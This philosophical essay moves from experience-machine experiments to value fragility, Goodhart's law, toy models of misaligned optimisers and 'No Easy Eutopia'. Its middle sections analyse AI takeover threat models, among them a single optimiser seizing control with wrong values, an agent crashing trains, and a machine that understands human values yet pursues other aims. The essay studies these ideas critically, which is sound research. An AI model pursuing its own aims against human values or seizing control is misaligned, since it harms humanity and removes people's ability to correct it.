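Anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine also leaves everybody they have ever known. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that reluctance to do this isn't a bias, because it's reasonable to hold on to things you value. Kawall (1999) had already argued, in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-being*, that most people would turn down an extremely happy and productive *real* life if it meant never seeing their home, family or friends again. That life would be real, so refusing a big change can't by itself show that someone cares about reality.

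In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested how much relationships matter. He told 140 American adults that they could have a permanent place in a machine that serves one person. Life there would be far more enjoyable than ordinary life, and they would seem to spend time with improved versions of their favourite people. Forty-two per cent said that accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 people the same story, but added that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines and would never be in contact again. Of this group, 68 per cent accepted.

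Weijers thinks this shows that people matter to us more than reality does. But his result is awkward for hedonists too. The machine offers the same experiences in both stories, and they are much better than ordinary life even when family and friends are still around, so a hedonist should accept both times. Somebody who would accept only in the second story is apparently willing to give up a lot of pleasure to be with the actual people rather than enhanced copies of them. Being with the actual people is one kind of contact with reality, and perhaps the kind most people have in mind when they refuse.

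An experiment with a pill supports the same conclusion. Hindriks and Douven found that 29 per cent of participants would use a short version of Nozick's machine, while 53 per cent would take a pill that makes experiences more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against comparing these directly, because someone on the pill still sees the world as it is. That makes the pill a poor test of Nozick's argument. But the results suggest that many people object less to artificial good feelings than to leaving the world and everyone in it.

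### When the pleasure is equal

Boris could choose either reality or a lot of extra pleasure. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, notes that people who choose the machine for him need not be hedonists, since they may think that reality matters but that this much pleasure matters more. De Brigard's results fit this reading, since far more people chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. Rowland therefore rewrote the story to make Boris exactly as happy either way, and gave it to 81 people online. Seventy-three of them (90 per cent) said that he should choose reality.

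Participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. Weijers and Nicholls also point to what they call the freebie problem. Someone who is 99 per cent confident that only pleasure matters should still choose the real life over an equally pleasant one in the machine, in case they're wrong, because they lose no pleasure by doing so. They would therefore give the same answer as someone who cares deeply about living in reality.

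Rowland partly answers this, because participants also had to explain their choice. Most of those who chose reality said that it matters in itself, and only one said that it made no difference. I think this answers the missing option but not the freebie problem, which concerns how much reality matters, because nobody in the study had to give anything up.

Economists have tested choices in which the real thing costs money. *Red or Blue Pill?* (Arrieta and Bolte, 2023) describes a registered plan for an experiment in which participants decide on behalf of someone called Alex. Alex wants two economics books with handwritten notes from their authors, and the alternative is the same books with indistinguishable forged notes. Participants say how much of a surprise cash bonus they would take from Alex to get the genuine notes, including when Alex will never learn which set arrived. *What You Don't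 Know May Hurt You* (Arrieta Zefferino) reports results from similar choices made for others. For 42 per cent of participants, a person's welfare didn't depend on what the person believed, for 22 per cent it depended only on that, and for 29 per cent it depended on both belief and reality. These results are hard to explain by the choice costing nothing or by fear of an unfamiliar life, though a forged note is a trivial deception compared with a lifetime in a tank.

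### How well the hedonist's replies hold up

Status quo bias probably explains some refusals of Nozick's original machine. But it can't explain why people chose reality for Rowland's Boris, who has no settled life to protect. And some of what looks like status quo bias is attachment to particular people.

Another reply is that people don't accept the story as told. They worry that the machine will break down, or that its pleasures won't be as good as promised. Weijers found this "imaginative resistance" in 34 per cent of the students who refused Nozick's machine (about 22 of 66). Without them, 44 students still refuse and 13 accept. Some of the 44 may have had similar doubts without mentioning them, but the result would reverse only if most of them did. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found failures of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who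 chose reality, compared with 39 per cent of laypeople. The long consensus among philosophers is therefore not much better evidence than the students' answers.

The remaining reply is that caring about reality usually leads to more pleasure. People who check whether their friends are loyal tend to end up with better friends and happier lives. A creature that wanted only pleasure could learn to care about the truth in this way, and keep caring about it even when offered an experience machine, the one situation where doing so no longer leads to more pleasure. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein defends a version of this reply, in which the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. The experiments don't count for or against his view, because it predicts the same answers as Nozick's. The claim that pleasure lies behind every desire therefore needs evidence of its own. Even if it were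 true, the origin of a desire wouldn't settle whether its object is worth having, since someone who took up the piano as a child to earn sweets can still be right to value music for itself.

### Ten billion machines

Suppose a whole civilisation moves into experience machines. Ten billion people each live in a separate machine, surrounded by simulated companions who feel nothing. Many of these people believe they are raising children, but the children do not exist. Their pleasure could be as varied and intense as anyone likes, so a hedonist would have no objection.

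The case is very different if the machines are connected, so that everyone's companions are the other people in the tanks. Nozick considered this in 1989 and thought it less objectionable, but still objectionable, because people want their world to be actual as well as shared. The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees. In *Reality+* (2022), he argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of processes in a computer, and that people can live fully meaningful lives among them. Users of virtual reality make their own choices, whereas Nozick's machine plays them a programme. Chalmers also doesn't think a virtual world's artificiality rules out a meaningful life, since cities are artificial too.

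Chalmers also thinks that people who have lived in a simulation since birth have mostly true beliefs about their surroundings. Their word "tree" has always referred to digital trees, so they are right when they say there is a tree outside. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who learned the word outside the simulation, entered it at forty and then forgot entering. Like Nozick's customers, that person is wrong about where they are and what happened to them.

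It is therefore worth separating several losses that the original machine combines. All of the civilisations below have given up natural physical surroundings.

| How the inhabitants live | Other people | Truth about their situation | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with scripted experiences, having forgotten moving in | No | No | No |
| Together in a virtual world, having forgotten moving in | Yes | No | Yes, in part |
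| Together in a virtual world, knowing that it is one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| With only the feeling of having discovered something or helped a friend | No | No | No |

Achievement survives "in part" because only some kinds of achievement do. A mathematician who proves a theorem in a virtual office has still proved it, and someone who comforts a grieving neighbour there has comforted a real person. But a chemist who has forgotten moving in may believe that an experiment revealed how matter behaves, when it only revealed how the software behaves.

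In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) points to Second Life, an online virtual world whose users find meaning and fulfilment in what they do there. This is good evidence for Chalmers's view, but weaker evidence that reality doesn't matter, because Second Life's users know they are in a virtual world and spend their time there with other real people.

Minds in the last row don't even need a virtual world. Like the simulated mountaineer who is only ever at the summit, they have the feeling of success without the work or the friend, and their civilisation is well on its way to becoming hedonium. Someone who thinks a virtual future lacks only physical surroundings should find the third row nearly as good as ordinary life and the last row a disaster, even if all four feel equally good.

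### From one person's choice to a whole future

Nozick asked whether plugging in would be the best possible life, or tied for best. Someone can say no and still think that ten billion happy lives in machines are far better than an empty galaxy. The survey percentages don't measure how much better. Weijers suggests that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because the share of people refusing the machine fell from 58 to 32 per cent. But the share who refuse doesn't measure how much each person values reality. It would fall from 100 per cent to zero if everybody went from valuing reality slightly more than the extra pleasure to valuing it slightly less.

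Some reasons for refusing also disappear when the question is about a civilisation. People born in a virtual world don't abandon a home or a family to live there, so a refusal based on that loss is no evidence that their lives go badly. They also didn't grow up wanting to live outside. If they have everything they want, as the button mind does, their lives are complete successes by the standard of preference satisfaction. Nozick would say they still lack something valuable. The surveys can't settle this, because everyone who answered them grew up in the ordinary world with ordinary desires.

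Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, came closer to asking about a whole future. Participants at a Chinese university imagined every sentient being connected to a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high, with no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future that we should want to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that putting everyone in the machine may lead participants to judge the case morally, and not just by how well each life goes. This objection is fair if the study is used to test hedonism about wellbeing, but it matters much less if the question is whether the future as a whole is good. The larger limitation is that Inglis removed companions, choices and the world all at once. The answers are strong evidence that people don't want a future of pleasure alone, but almost no evidence about whether they would want a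 shared virtual one.

Other losses occur only when a whole civilisation plugs in. If one astronomer does so, other people still know what the stars are, and the astronomer's family can still visit the tank. Once everyone has plugged in, nobody is left who knows that the tanks exist. Judging what is best for each of ten billion people separately would miss this loss, because each judgement assumes that the world outside carries on without that person.

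## A future shaped by values slightly different from one's own

A civilisation in experience machines may have everything people care about except contact with reality. If that one absence would ruin its future, then a future can come very close to what we want and still be worth almost nothing to us. Yudkowsky thinks the absence of any one of several things would do this. Other writers have since asked how often a small difference in values would do so much damage.

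### Three claims in one essay

Yudkowsky's central claim in *Value is Fragile* is that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. Metamorals are the standards people use to revise their morals, such as the concern for consistency that leads someone to give up a prejudice.

He supports this with three claims, and a reader could accept one without the others. The first is that human value has many dimensions. The second is that losing just one of them can make the whole future worthless, though he adds that only some losses would do this. The third is that nothing would bring the missing value back after such a loss.

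Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. The mind that replays one experience until the end of time has almost every human value except our dislike of repetition. He argues that an intelligent mind need not get tired of this, though many people feel it would. An efficient agent has to try various options to learn which is best, but once it has found a very good one, it does better to stick with it. Humans keep wanting novelty for its own sake, which he thinks is a quirk of how we evolved that other minds needn't share.

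The same example explains why the loss would be permanent. The mind might know that humans would hate its future, but repetition isn't a fault by its own values, so it has no reason to change its plans. This part of the argument is convincing if the mind has sole control, but much weaker if people who dislike repetition still have some power, because they can object.

Even if nobody aims at what we value, it takes a further argument to show that almost none of it will exist. Alex Turner, who researches AI alignment (how to give AI systems the right aims), suggests one. Even a passable future by human standards takes matter and energy, and most other goals are better served by using them for something else, so we shouldn't expect good lives to appear as a by-product. This argument works best for minds whose goals have nothing to do with ours. A mind that shares nearly all our values would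 spend its resources on much of what we want, so we would need a different argument to show that its future would lack most of what we value.

### How a good measure goes wrong at the extreme

That argument usually starts from Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways this can happen. Regressional Goodhart is the mild kind. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will rarely get the best ones, but can expect them to be somewhat worse than their height suggests and allow for that.

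Extremal Goodhart is worse, because the search goes so far beyond ordinary cases that the relationship between the measure and the goal changes. A coach who could choose a player of any height might end up with someone four metres tall who can't stand up, and could hardly have predicted this from data on ordinary players.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, tries to turn this into an argument for value fragility. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

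1. Among the situations people are familiar with, a slightly wrong measure of value rises and falls with the right one.
2. A very powerful optimiser searches a far larger range of possible futures, including arrangements of matter that nobody has ever seen.
3. In most of that range, the two measures no longer go together.
4. So the fact that a future gets the highest possible score on the wrong measure is no evidence about its real value. We should expect it to be about as good as a future picked at random.
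5. A random arrangement of matter and energy is worth nothing to us.

Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and says that its defenders need to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. Step 4 is a strong claim, because even when two measures differ greatly, a top score on one can still be evidence about the other.

### Splitting a budget of 100

An invented example shows how much the type of mistake matters. Suppose a civilisation splits 100 units of resources between happiness (h) and variety (v), and the true value of its future is √(hv). If either is missing, the future is worth nothing, which is roughly Yudkowsky's view of a future without boredom. The best split is 50 units each, which gives a value of 50.

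Suppose an optimiser with slightly different values takes over and maximises h^0.6 · v^0.4, which gives happiness a little too much weight. For any formula of the form h^a · v^(1−a), the best choice is h = 100a. (The logarithm of the formula is a·ln h + (1−a)·ln(100−h), and it is largest where its derivative, a/h − (1−a)/(100−h), is zero.) The optimiser therefore picks 60 and 40, and the true value is √2,400, or about 49. This is about 2 per cent below the best possible true value, even though the optimiser fully maximised the wrong values.

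| Weight on happiness (a) | Happiness / variety | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 / 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 60 / 40 | 49 |
| 0.8 | 80 / 20 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 90 / 10 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 99 / 1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 100 / 0 | 0 |

An optimiser that gives happiness nine times the weight of variety still achieves 60 per cent of the possible value. An optimiser ruins the future only if it gives variety no weight or almost no weight.

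An optimiser can also make a fatal mistake without omitting either good. Suppose another optimiser gives both goods almost the right weights but adds them up, maximising 0.51h + 0.49v, even though neither good is worth much without the other. For every split between 45/55 and 55/45, its score is within half a point of the true value, so somebody who tested it on ordinary cases would hardly notice a problem. But each unit it moves from variety to happiness raises its score by 0.02, so it moves them all. Its score then reaches 51, while the true value falls to 0.

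Even a tiny difference in values can make each side see the other's future as worthless. Carlsmith asks what would stop hedonists from dividing, after enough reflection, into groups with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, which he calls hedonium-1 and hedonium-2. If each group values only its own exact kind of bliss, each will turn all 100 units into that kind and value the other's universe at 0, even though the two kinds might differ in only one detail of a circuit. If each group instead valued the other's bliss nine-tenths as much as its own, it would value the other's universe at 90. Yudkowsky seems to expect that fraction to fall fast as the two kinds diverge. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, he imagines an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and predicts that value would drop rapidly as the definition mutates. This claim is much broader than the one about boredom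 because it covers small changes in many directions, and the boredom example does little to support it.

So the kind of error matters more than its size. The zeros in the budget example also depend on how happiness and variety combine. If the true value were just their average, leaving out variety would not reduce it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved something similar in a more general model. People care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a robot maximises a measure that covers only some of them. If the robot's optimisation settles down, every attribute that the measure omits ends up at its lowest possible level, because the robot can always use the resources elsewhere. They note that this needn't be a bad outcome. The harm can be arbitrarily large only if no amount of the other attributes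 can make up for an unlimited fall in one, and the omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also found that people can do better by replacing the robot's measure at regular intervals as resources shift, which isn't possible with Yudkowsky's lone optimiser.

### Faces without noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples all set some component of value to zero. She says this is a strange thing to mean by "fragile" and implies little about smaller errors. Human faces would be fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a normal human face. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, just as a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom. But software trained on many photographs almost never produces a face without a nose.

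If machines learn values from examples in a similar way, they should make a different type of error. They might have a slightly different concept of justice, or care a bit too much about satisfaction relative to joy. Grace can't think of any such slight difference that would be an absolute disaster. In terms of the budget, she expects optimisers with a weight of 0.6 and sees no reason to expect 1.

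Critics of the analogy reply that face-generating software has an easier job because it produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser looks for whichever future scores highest on its measure. A fairer comparison would be to take a program that scores images by how face-like they are and search for the image with the highest score. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates some part of an image-recognition network, they often get noise and odd repeating patterns. A program can score ordinary photographs accurately and still give its top score to something no person would call a face.

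On this reply, machines can learn complicated human concepts, and the disagreement is about what they do with them. Grace's defenders answer that modern image generators don't work by maximising a score, so the problem never arises for them, however powerful they get. That is reassuring only if the systems that shape the future work in the same way. People can also tell at a glance whether a generated face looks right, and a bad one does no harm, so the makers can fix the software and try again. A designer of futures would have neither advantage, because nobody can check a million-year future at a glance, and one bad result in a million might be too many.

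(A machine might also understand human values very well and pursue something else. This is a serious worry, but it isn't about fragility, since it would arise even if slightly wrong values were harmless.)

### Close by what measure?

When Yudkowsky says "fragile" and Grace says "small", both assume that we can tell how far apart two sets of values are. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, points out that we have no agreed way to measure this. Two futures that seem similar to a person may be very different in the terms a machine uses to represent the world, and vice versa. The budget formula has the same problem. Deleting v is not much bigger than changing a digit if we count the symbols that change, but it is the largest change possible if we look at the weight on variety. Wentworth would therefore ask under which measures of distance value is fragile, rather than whether it is fragile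 at all.

Turner also thinks the question of whether value is fragile leaves out the process by which the future develops. He treats fragility as a kind of sensitivity. We change one thing about the starting point, such as the aims of the most powerful agent, and see how much worse the outcome gets. The answer depends on the process as well as on the change. Two people may agree completely about what is valuable and how far off the agent's aims are, yet disagree about fragility because they imagine different processes. One calls value fragile because they imagine a single maximiser taking over the world in a week, while the other disagrees because they imagine slow change, with people correcting mistakes along the way. Turner would rather ask which changes in values ruin the outcome of a given process, which processes cope well with a given change in values, and which processes humans are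 likely to set going.

Wentworth would prefer to leave the process out as far as possible, and to let it enter only through the set of futures that are reachable. He has a rough picture of how this might work. Near the best possible future w*, we can approximate the value of a nearby future w as

u(w) ≈ u(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how sharply value falls in each direction. If the reachable futures differ from the best one only in directions where value falls gently, then all of them are nearly as good. If they differ in a steep direction, a small error costs a lot.

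In the budget example, there is only one direction to move in, and the approximation is 50 − (h − 50)²/100. At h = 60 it gives 49, which is right. At h = 100 it gives 25, but the true value is 0. So this kind of analysis explains why small errors near the best future can lose little value, but it fails for the extreme futures Yudkowsky worries about. Wentworth himself says the picture has a long list of problems.

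### Proofs that a wrong measure is safe or ruinous

If the wrong measure differs from the right one by at most ε for every option the optimiser could choose, then choosing the option that scores best on the wrong measure loses at most 2ε of real value compared with the best option. The chosen option's real value is at most ε below its score. That score is at least as high as the score of the truly best option, which is itself at most ε below that option's real value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives this result as a correction to the idea that small discrepancies always become important under optimisation. But the guarantee requires the error to be small for every option, and an error that is small in all the cases anyone has tested may be far larger in the cases an optimiser finds.

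In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study errors that are rare instead of small. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and humans give each one a value between 0 and 1. Researchers build an agent and ensure that its values differ from human values in at most a fraction β of the states. The agent then becomes an ever more powerful optimiser. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if this growing power drives human value to the lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and the agent's method of optimising.

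They prove that if humans don't all rate the states the same, and don't regard any state as perfect, catastrophic values can pass the test as soon as β allows a single mistake. They illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction that an agent controls:

| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
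| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with humans about three of the four outcomes but will still crash the trains. With a million states, it could be right about 999,999 of them and still choose the worst. The result is less bleak if humans regard some states as perfect and their ratings take at least three different values. Then an agent is certain to end up in a terrible state only if it undervalues every perfect state and overvalues a terrible one, which takes eleven mistakes if there are ten perfect states.

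This theorem is consistent with the guarantee about small errors, because the agent's error about the crash covers the whole scale from 0 to 1, so ε is 1 and the guarantee rules nothing out. Cross and colleagues also prove only that catastrophic values could pass the test, and they don't estimate how likely this is. Grace could accept the theorem and still argue that a system that learned from examples is unlikely to get everything right except the crash.

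*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines how errors in a measured score behave at the extremes. It treats the score as the true goal plus an error, and models optimisation by keeping only cases that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit. In one model, the goal and the error both follow bell curves, so extreme values are very rare, and the goal varies more than the error. The goal then keeps rising with the threshold. If the goal has a variance of 2 and an unrelated error has a variance of 1, about two-thirds of a very high score comes from the goal. The correlation between the score and the goal still falls to zero among the top cases, but Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" because the goal itself keeps rising.

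This is a problem for Carlsmith's reconstruction of the argument, in which steps 3 and 4 infer from the breakdown of a correlation that the future will be no better than a random one. In the bell-curve model, the correlation breaks down among the top cases, yet all of them are excellent. The argument needs a reason to think that the highest scores come mostly from error.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's model, errors in measuring the goal are "heavy-tailed", meaning that huge ones are much less rare than on a bell curve, and they tend to be largest where the goal is smallest. A very high score is then almost always due to a huge error, so as one selects for higher scores, the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already shown that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising is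 useless for the true goal or harmful to it. Nobody knows whether our errors in judging whole futures are heavy-tailed. The hedonium universe might be a sign that they are, since hedonists think it is the best possible future and many other people think it is worth almost nothing.

### Other people, and oneself later on

Carlsmith points out that the five steps include no threshold for how different two sets of values have to be, so they seem to apply not just to machines or aliens but to any two people who don't want exactly the same thing. Some of his friends would be content with a future that repeats the best experience for ever, or with life in an experience machine. If they would still endorse this on reflection, Yudkowsky seems committed to seeing them much as he sees a "paperclipper", his standard example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Classical utilitarians and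 negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, think in very similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and a negative utilitarian would empty it. Ordinary selfishness raises the same problem, because selfish people each want good things for themselves.

A person's values can change a little after they read a book, fall in love or feel ill. Anyone who wouldn't trust the future to people with slightly different values would therefore have to distrust their own later self too, and could trust only the person they are now.

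Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this. Carlsmith thinks many people would create futures far better than paperclips. He follows the argument this far to show where its premises lead if nobody limits them. He suggests that we might learn how far to trust the premises about AI from cases where they fail between humans.

Grace starts from the same fact and draws a more optimistic conclusion. If people would still disagree somewhat after any amount of reflection, then "human values" covers a range. Even one person might reach different values within that range, depending on accidents in how their reflection went. A future controlled by an AI with values in the range would be no worse for you, on average, than one controlled by other people. She admits that you could still lose a great deal if your ideal future is vastly better than anyone else's and you had expected to control a share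 of the future.

Most people would presumably be glad to learn that a thoughtful friend's values had shaped the next million years, even if they would have done some things differently. Anyone who feels this way thinks that some small differences in values are harmless. They can still fear a future without boredom, but they need a reason specific to boredom, because a general argument against small differences would also apply to the friend's values.

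Carlsmith also distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. Value fragility is about how much is lost when people's values on reflection differ slightly. What he calls "extremely non-convergent reflection" is the claim that people who start out slightly different will still have at least somewhat different values after they have reflected.

Two people would ruin the future for each other only if their values still differed after long reflection and a small difference in values were enough to lose most of the future's value. Either condition could hold without the other. A Catholic nurse and an atheist economist might come to exactly the same values after a thousand years of thought, and then it wouldn't matter to them how fragile value is. Or they might end up with weights of 0.5 and 0.6 on happiness, and each would lose only 2 per cent of the value in the other's future.

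Yudkowsky argues that reflection won't make the values of different minds converge. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, so intelligent minds tend to correct them and end up with similar beliefs. Having an unusual goal doesn't cause errors of this kind. Carlsmith replies that this is just as true of humans, whose values are also conflicting impulses that each person sorts out in their own way. Similar brains and upbringings may help people converge, but he hasn't seen anyone show that they help enough. Someone who expects all humans to converge and no machine to join them is making two empirical predictions, and needs evidence for both.

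### How hard anyone would push

Yudkowsky's essay leaves it unclear whether slightly different values lead to a bad future only when optimisation is extreme. Carlsmith is inclined to think so, at least for values that really are similar. The paperclip example can mislead us because a paperclip maker's values are far from human ones, so it produces little that humans want even if it optimises only weakly. Hedonists and preference theorists are a better test. They favour different options only when they can search far outside ordinary life, and nobody has worked out how far.

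Suppose the civilisation starts with its budget split into 20 units of happiness and 80 of variety, so the true value is 40. An optimiser that gives variety no weight starts moving resources from variety to happiness. At 50 and 50, the value reaches its maximum of 50. At 80 and 20 it is back to 40, and it falls to 0 only when the last unit has moved. The flaw that eventually destroys all the value therefore improves the outcome for the first 30 units moved.

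Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a version of this, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". In their model, a designer gives an agent a fixed measure of how good outcomes are. If the agent is capable enough, a measure that keeps it safe has to contain a huge amount of information about what the designer wants. Describing one safe outcome isn't enough, because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, and so may the next. The designer needs a long list of alternatives, perhaps millions or billions of them. But if the agent optimises only gently, staying close to some default behaviour, even a measure with very little information in it can do better than the default. (This assumes that some of the equally promising defaults turn out better than others.)

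The pessimistic half of this result rests on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of any other. This is close to assuming step 4, and it rules out the kind of learning from examples that Grace has in mind. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, so an agent can generalise within a group but not between groups. They argue that the information needed could still be enormous.

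It is also uncertain whether powerful minds would optimise in this way at all. Carlsmith notes that the picture of a paperclip maximiser includes several assumptions besides the odd goal. Its value grows in proportion to the resources it uses, it cares about the distant future as much as the present, and it wants only one thing. A mind that got 99 per cent of what it wanted from a single solar system would have much less reason to rearrange the galaxy, though it might still do so for the last 1 per cent. Some minds might also follow rules about how to act, which don't fit easily into the picture of maximising anything. (Carlsmith is less sure that having many such minds, with different values, would help.)

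People could also choose not to optimise fully. One proposal is the "quantiliser", which picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of options instead of taking the best one. Carlsmith raises the objection that a less optimised future sounds worse by definition. That is true for someone who is certain that they have the right measure. But someone who uses 0.51h + 0.49v and suspects that the right measure might be √(hv) has a good reason to stop early. If they choose h = 55 and v = 45, they give up less than one point of the 51 they could have scored by choosing h = 100 and v = 0. If their suspicion is right, the future they chose is worth 49.7, and the other would have been worth nothing.

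## A free, happy and abundant world that might still fall far short

The optimisers in the budget examples ruined the future by maximising a flawed measure. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, argues that a future with no such optimiser could also lose most of its value. It describes a world that almost anybody would be delighted to reach, and argues that this world may still fall far short of what people could have achieved.

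"No Easy Eutopia" calls this world common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere, as they prefer, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they have many groups and cultures to choose from. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, and the Earth is a natural paradise again. Animals and digital beings suffer very little.

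Someone who mainly wants people to be able to live as they choose should consider this world nearly perfect. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that it would be far better than ours. They claim only that it may have less than half the value of the best achievable futures, and perhaps a tiny fraction.

### Measuring a future with a gamble

We need a scale to say that one future has half the value of another. MacAskill and Moorhouse fix two points on it. Extinction, with no morally valuable successor to humanity, has a value of 0. A best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. They place any other future F on the scale by comparing F for certain with a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. If the two are equally good when p is 0.8, F has a value of 0.8.

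A mostly-great future has a value above 0.5, and a near-best future, or "eutopia", has a value above 0.9. If common-sense utopia isn't mostly great, then a 60 per cent chance of eutopia, with extinction otherwise, is better than a certainty of common-sense utopia, because the gamble's expected value is at least 0.54 (0.6 × 0.9). Few people would agree. MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse's username) summarise the essay in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025). They say their intuitions strongly favour common-sense utopia over a 10 per cent chance of a best-case future, but they think these intuitions are mistaken.

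Forethought adds that a gamble can be the better thing to hope for and still be wrong to choose, perhaps because nobody should take such risks with other people's lives. This removes some of the strangeness, but most people wouldn't even hope for the gamble. Because the gambles define the scale, anyone who has thought it through and still ranks common-sense utopia above a 90 per cent chance of a best feasible future values that utopia at more than 0.9. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore need arguments that would change how people rank the gambles.

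### Flaws that its inhabitants might not notice

For most of the time since farming began, societies have included slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. Many people think something just as serious is happening today. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care about animals point to tens of billions of animals living in misery on farms. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that grave flaws are normal and easy to miss. But the views they list contradict one another, so they can't all be right about today's world. And the failure of past societies to see their own wrongs is limited evidence about a much richer and better-informed civilisation.

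Common-sense utopia leaves several questions open, and a wrong answer to any of them might lose most of the possible value. One question is how large civilisation should be. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and common-sense utopia occupies one solar system. Its inhabitants would gain nothing from a larger civilisation, so they have no reason to feel that anything is missing. Expanding is also risky. A critical-level view subtracts a threshold from each being's lifetime wellbeing. If the threshold is 3, a digital being with a lifetime wellbeing of 1, run for one task and then deleted, counts as minus 2. On this view, a galaxy full of such beings would be worse than an empty one, even if they were all glad to exist.

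The treatment of digital beings raises a similar problem. People might own them and use them like any other software. They could be free of suffering, as common-sense utopia requires, and still be much worse off than they might have been. Owning them may also be wrong even if they enjoy their work, and it may be bad in itself when one dies because nobody runs it any more. Giving digital beings full rights avoids these problems, but they could then multiply quickly, become most of the electorate and end up running society. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance might then regard almost everything worthwhile as lost.

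People might also act on the wrong theory of wellbeing. They could engineer their own and their children's preferences so that they are all content with mediocre lives. In that case, there might be no complaints.

Finally, the future might have too little variety. Imagine a world where a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives, and another with the same number of exact copies of the best-off person from the first. Forethought's *The Saturation View* explains why nearly all standard theories of population ethics favour the copies:

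1. Take the varied world and raise everybody to the wellbeing of the best-off person. Some people gain and nobody loses, so the world is now better.
2. This improved world has the same number of people as the world of copies, all at the same level of wellbeing. If only numbers and levels matter, the two worlds are equally good.
3. So the world of copies is better than the varied world we started with.

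MacAskill rejects step 2 because he thinks the kinds of lives a world contains also matter. He illustrates this by sorting possible experiences into nine kinds on a three-by-three grid. Wellbeing in one cell adds value to that cell and its neighbours, and each cell's value can approach 1 but never reach it. A world of copies can add value to at most six cells, so its total value stays below 6, while a varied world's total can approach 9.

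On those numbers, the copies could still achieve almost two-thirds of the maximum, which is enough for a mostly-great future. But MacAskill thinks a realistic grid would have at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each kind of experience lighting only a tiny patch. In that case, copies would achieve almost none of the possible value. MacAskill notes in a follow-up post that even a joyful future with a great variety of human-like lives might achieve only a small fraction of it, because it would lack the experiences of AI or alien-like beings. The size of the loss therefore depends on the size of the patches, which MacAskill sets mainly by his intuition that a perfect world would need enormous diversity.

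The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from the extra variety. MacAskill replies that variety improves the pattern of value in the world rather than any particular life. He compares it to choosing a life of many wonderful experiences over one that repeats its best moment forever. The varied life is better as a whole, even though some of its moments are less good than they could have been. *The Reified Referent* argues that the view's main mistake is its talk of a pattern, which invites us to count the experience of a fictional character. The comparison does seem to need somebody who lives through the universe's whole life, as a person lives through their own, and MacAskill offers that idea only as a poetic way of putting the thought.

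MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that common-sense utopia seems near-perfect to us for the same reason that people expect one promotion or one house to make them happy. Once they get it, they raise their expectations and see how much better things could be. But people can become dissatisfied with something that is as good as they first thought. Rising expectations would explain why a society is never satisfied, but they aren't evidence that it has achieved less than half of the possible value.

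### Multiplying the factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a future's other merits often can't make up for these flaws, because its value may be more like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, than a sum. They give the example of a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. If the third score were 0.9, the product would be about 0.64.

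Their toy model multiplies several factors, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 1/2, so the product of N factors averages 1/2ᴺ. With five factors, the mean value is about 0.03, the top quarter of futures begins at 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile is 0.48. Only about 1.6 per cent of futures reach half that 99.9th-percentile value.

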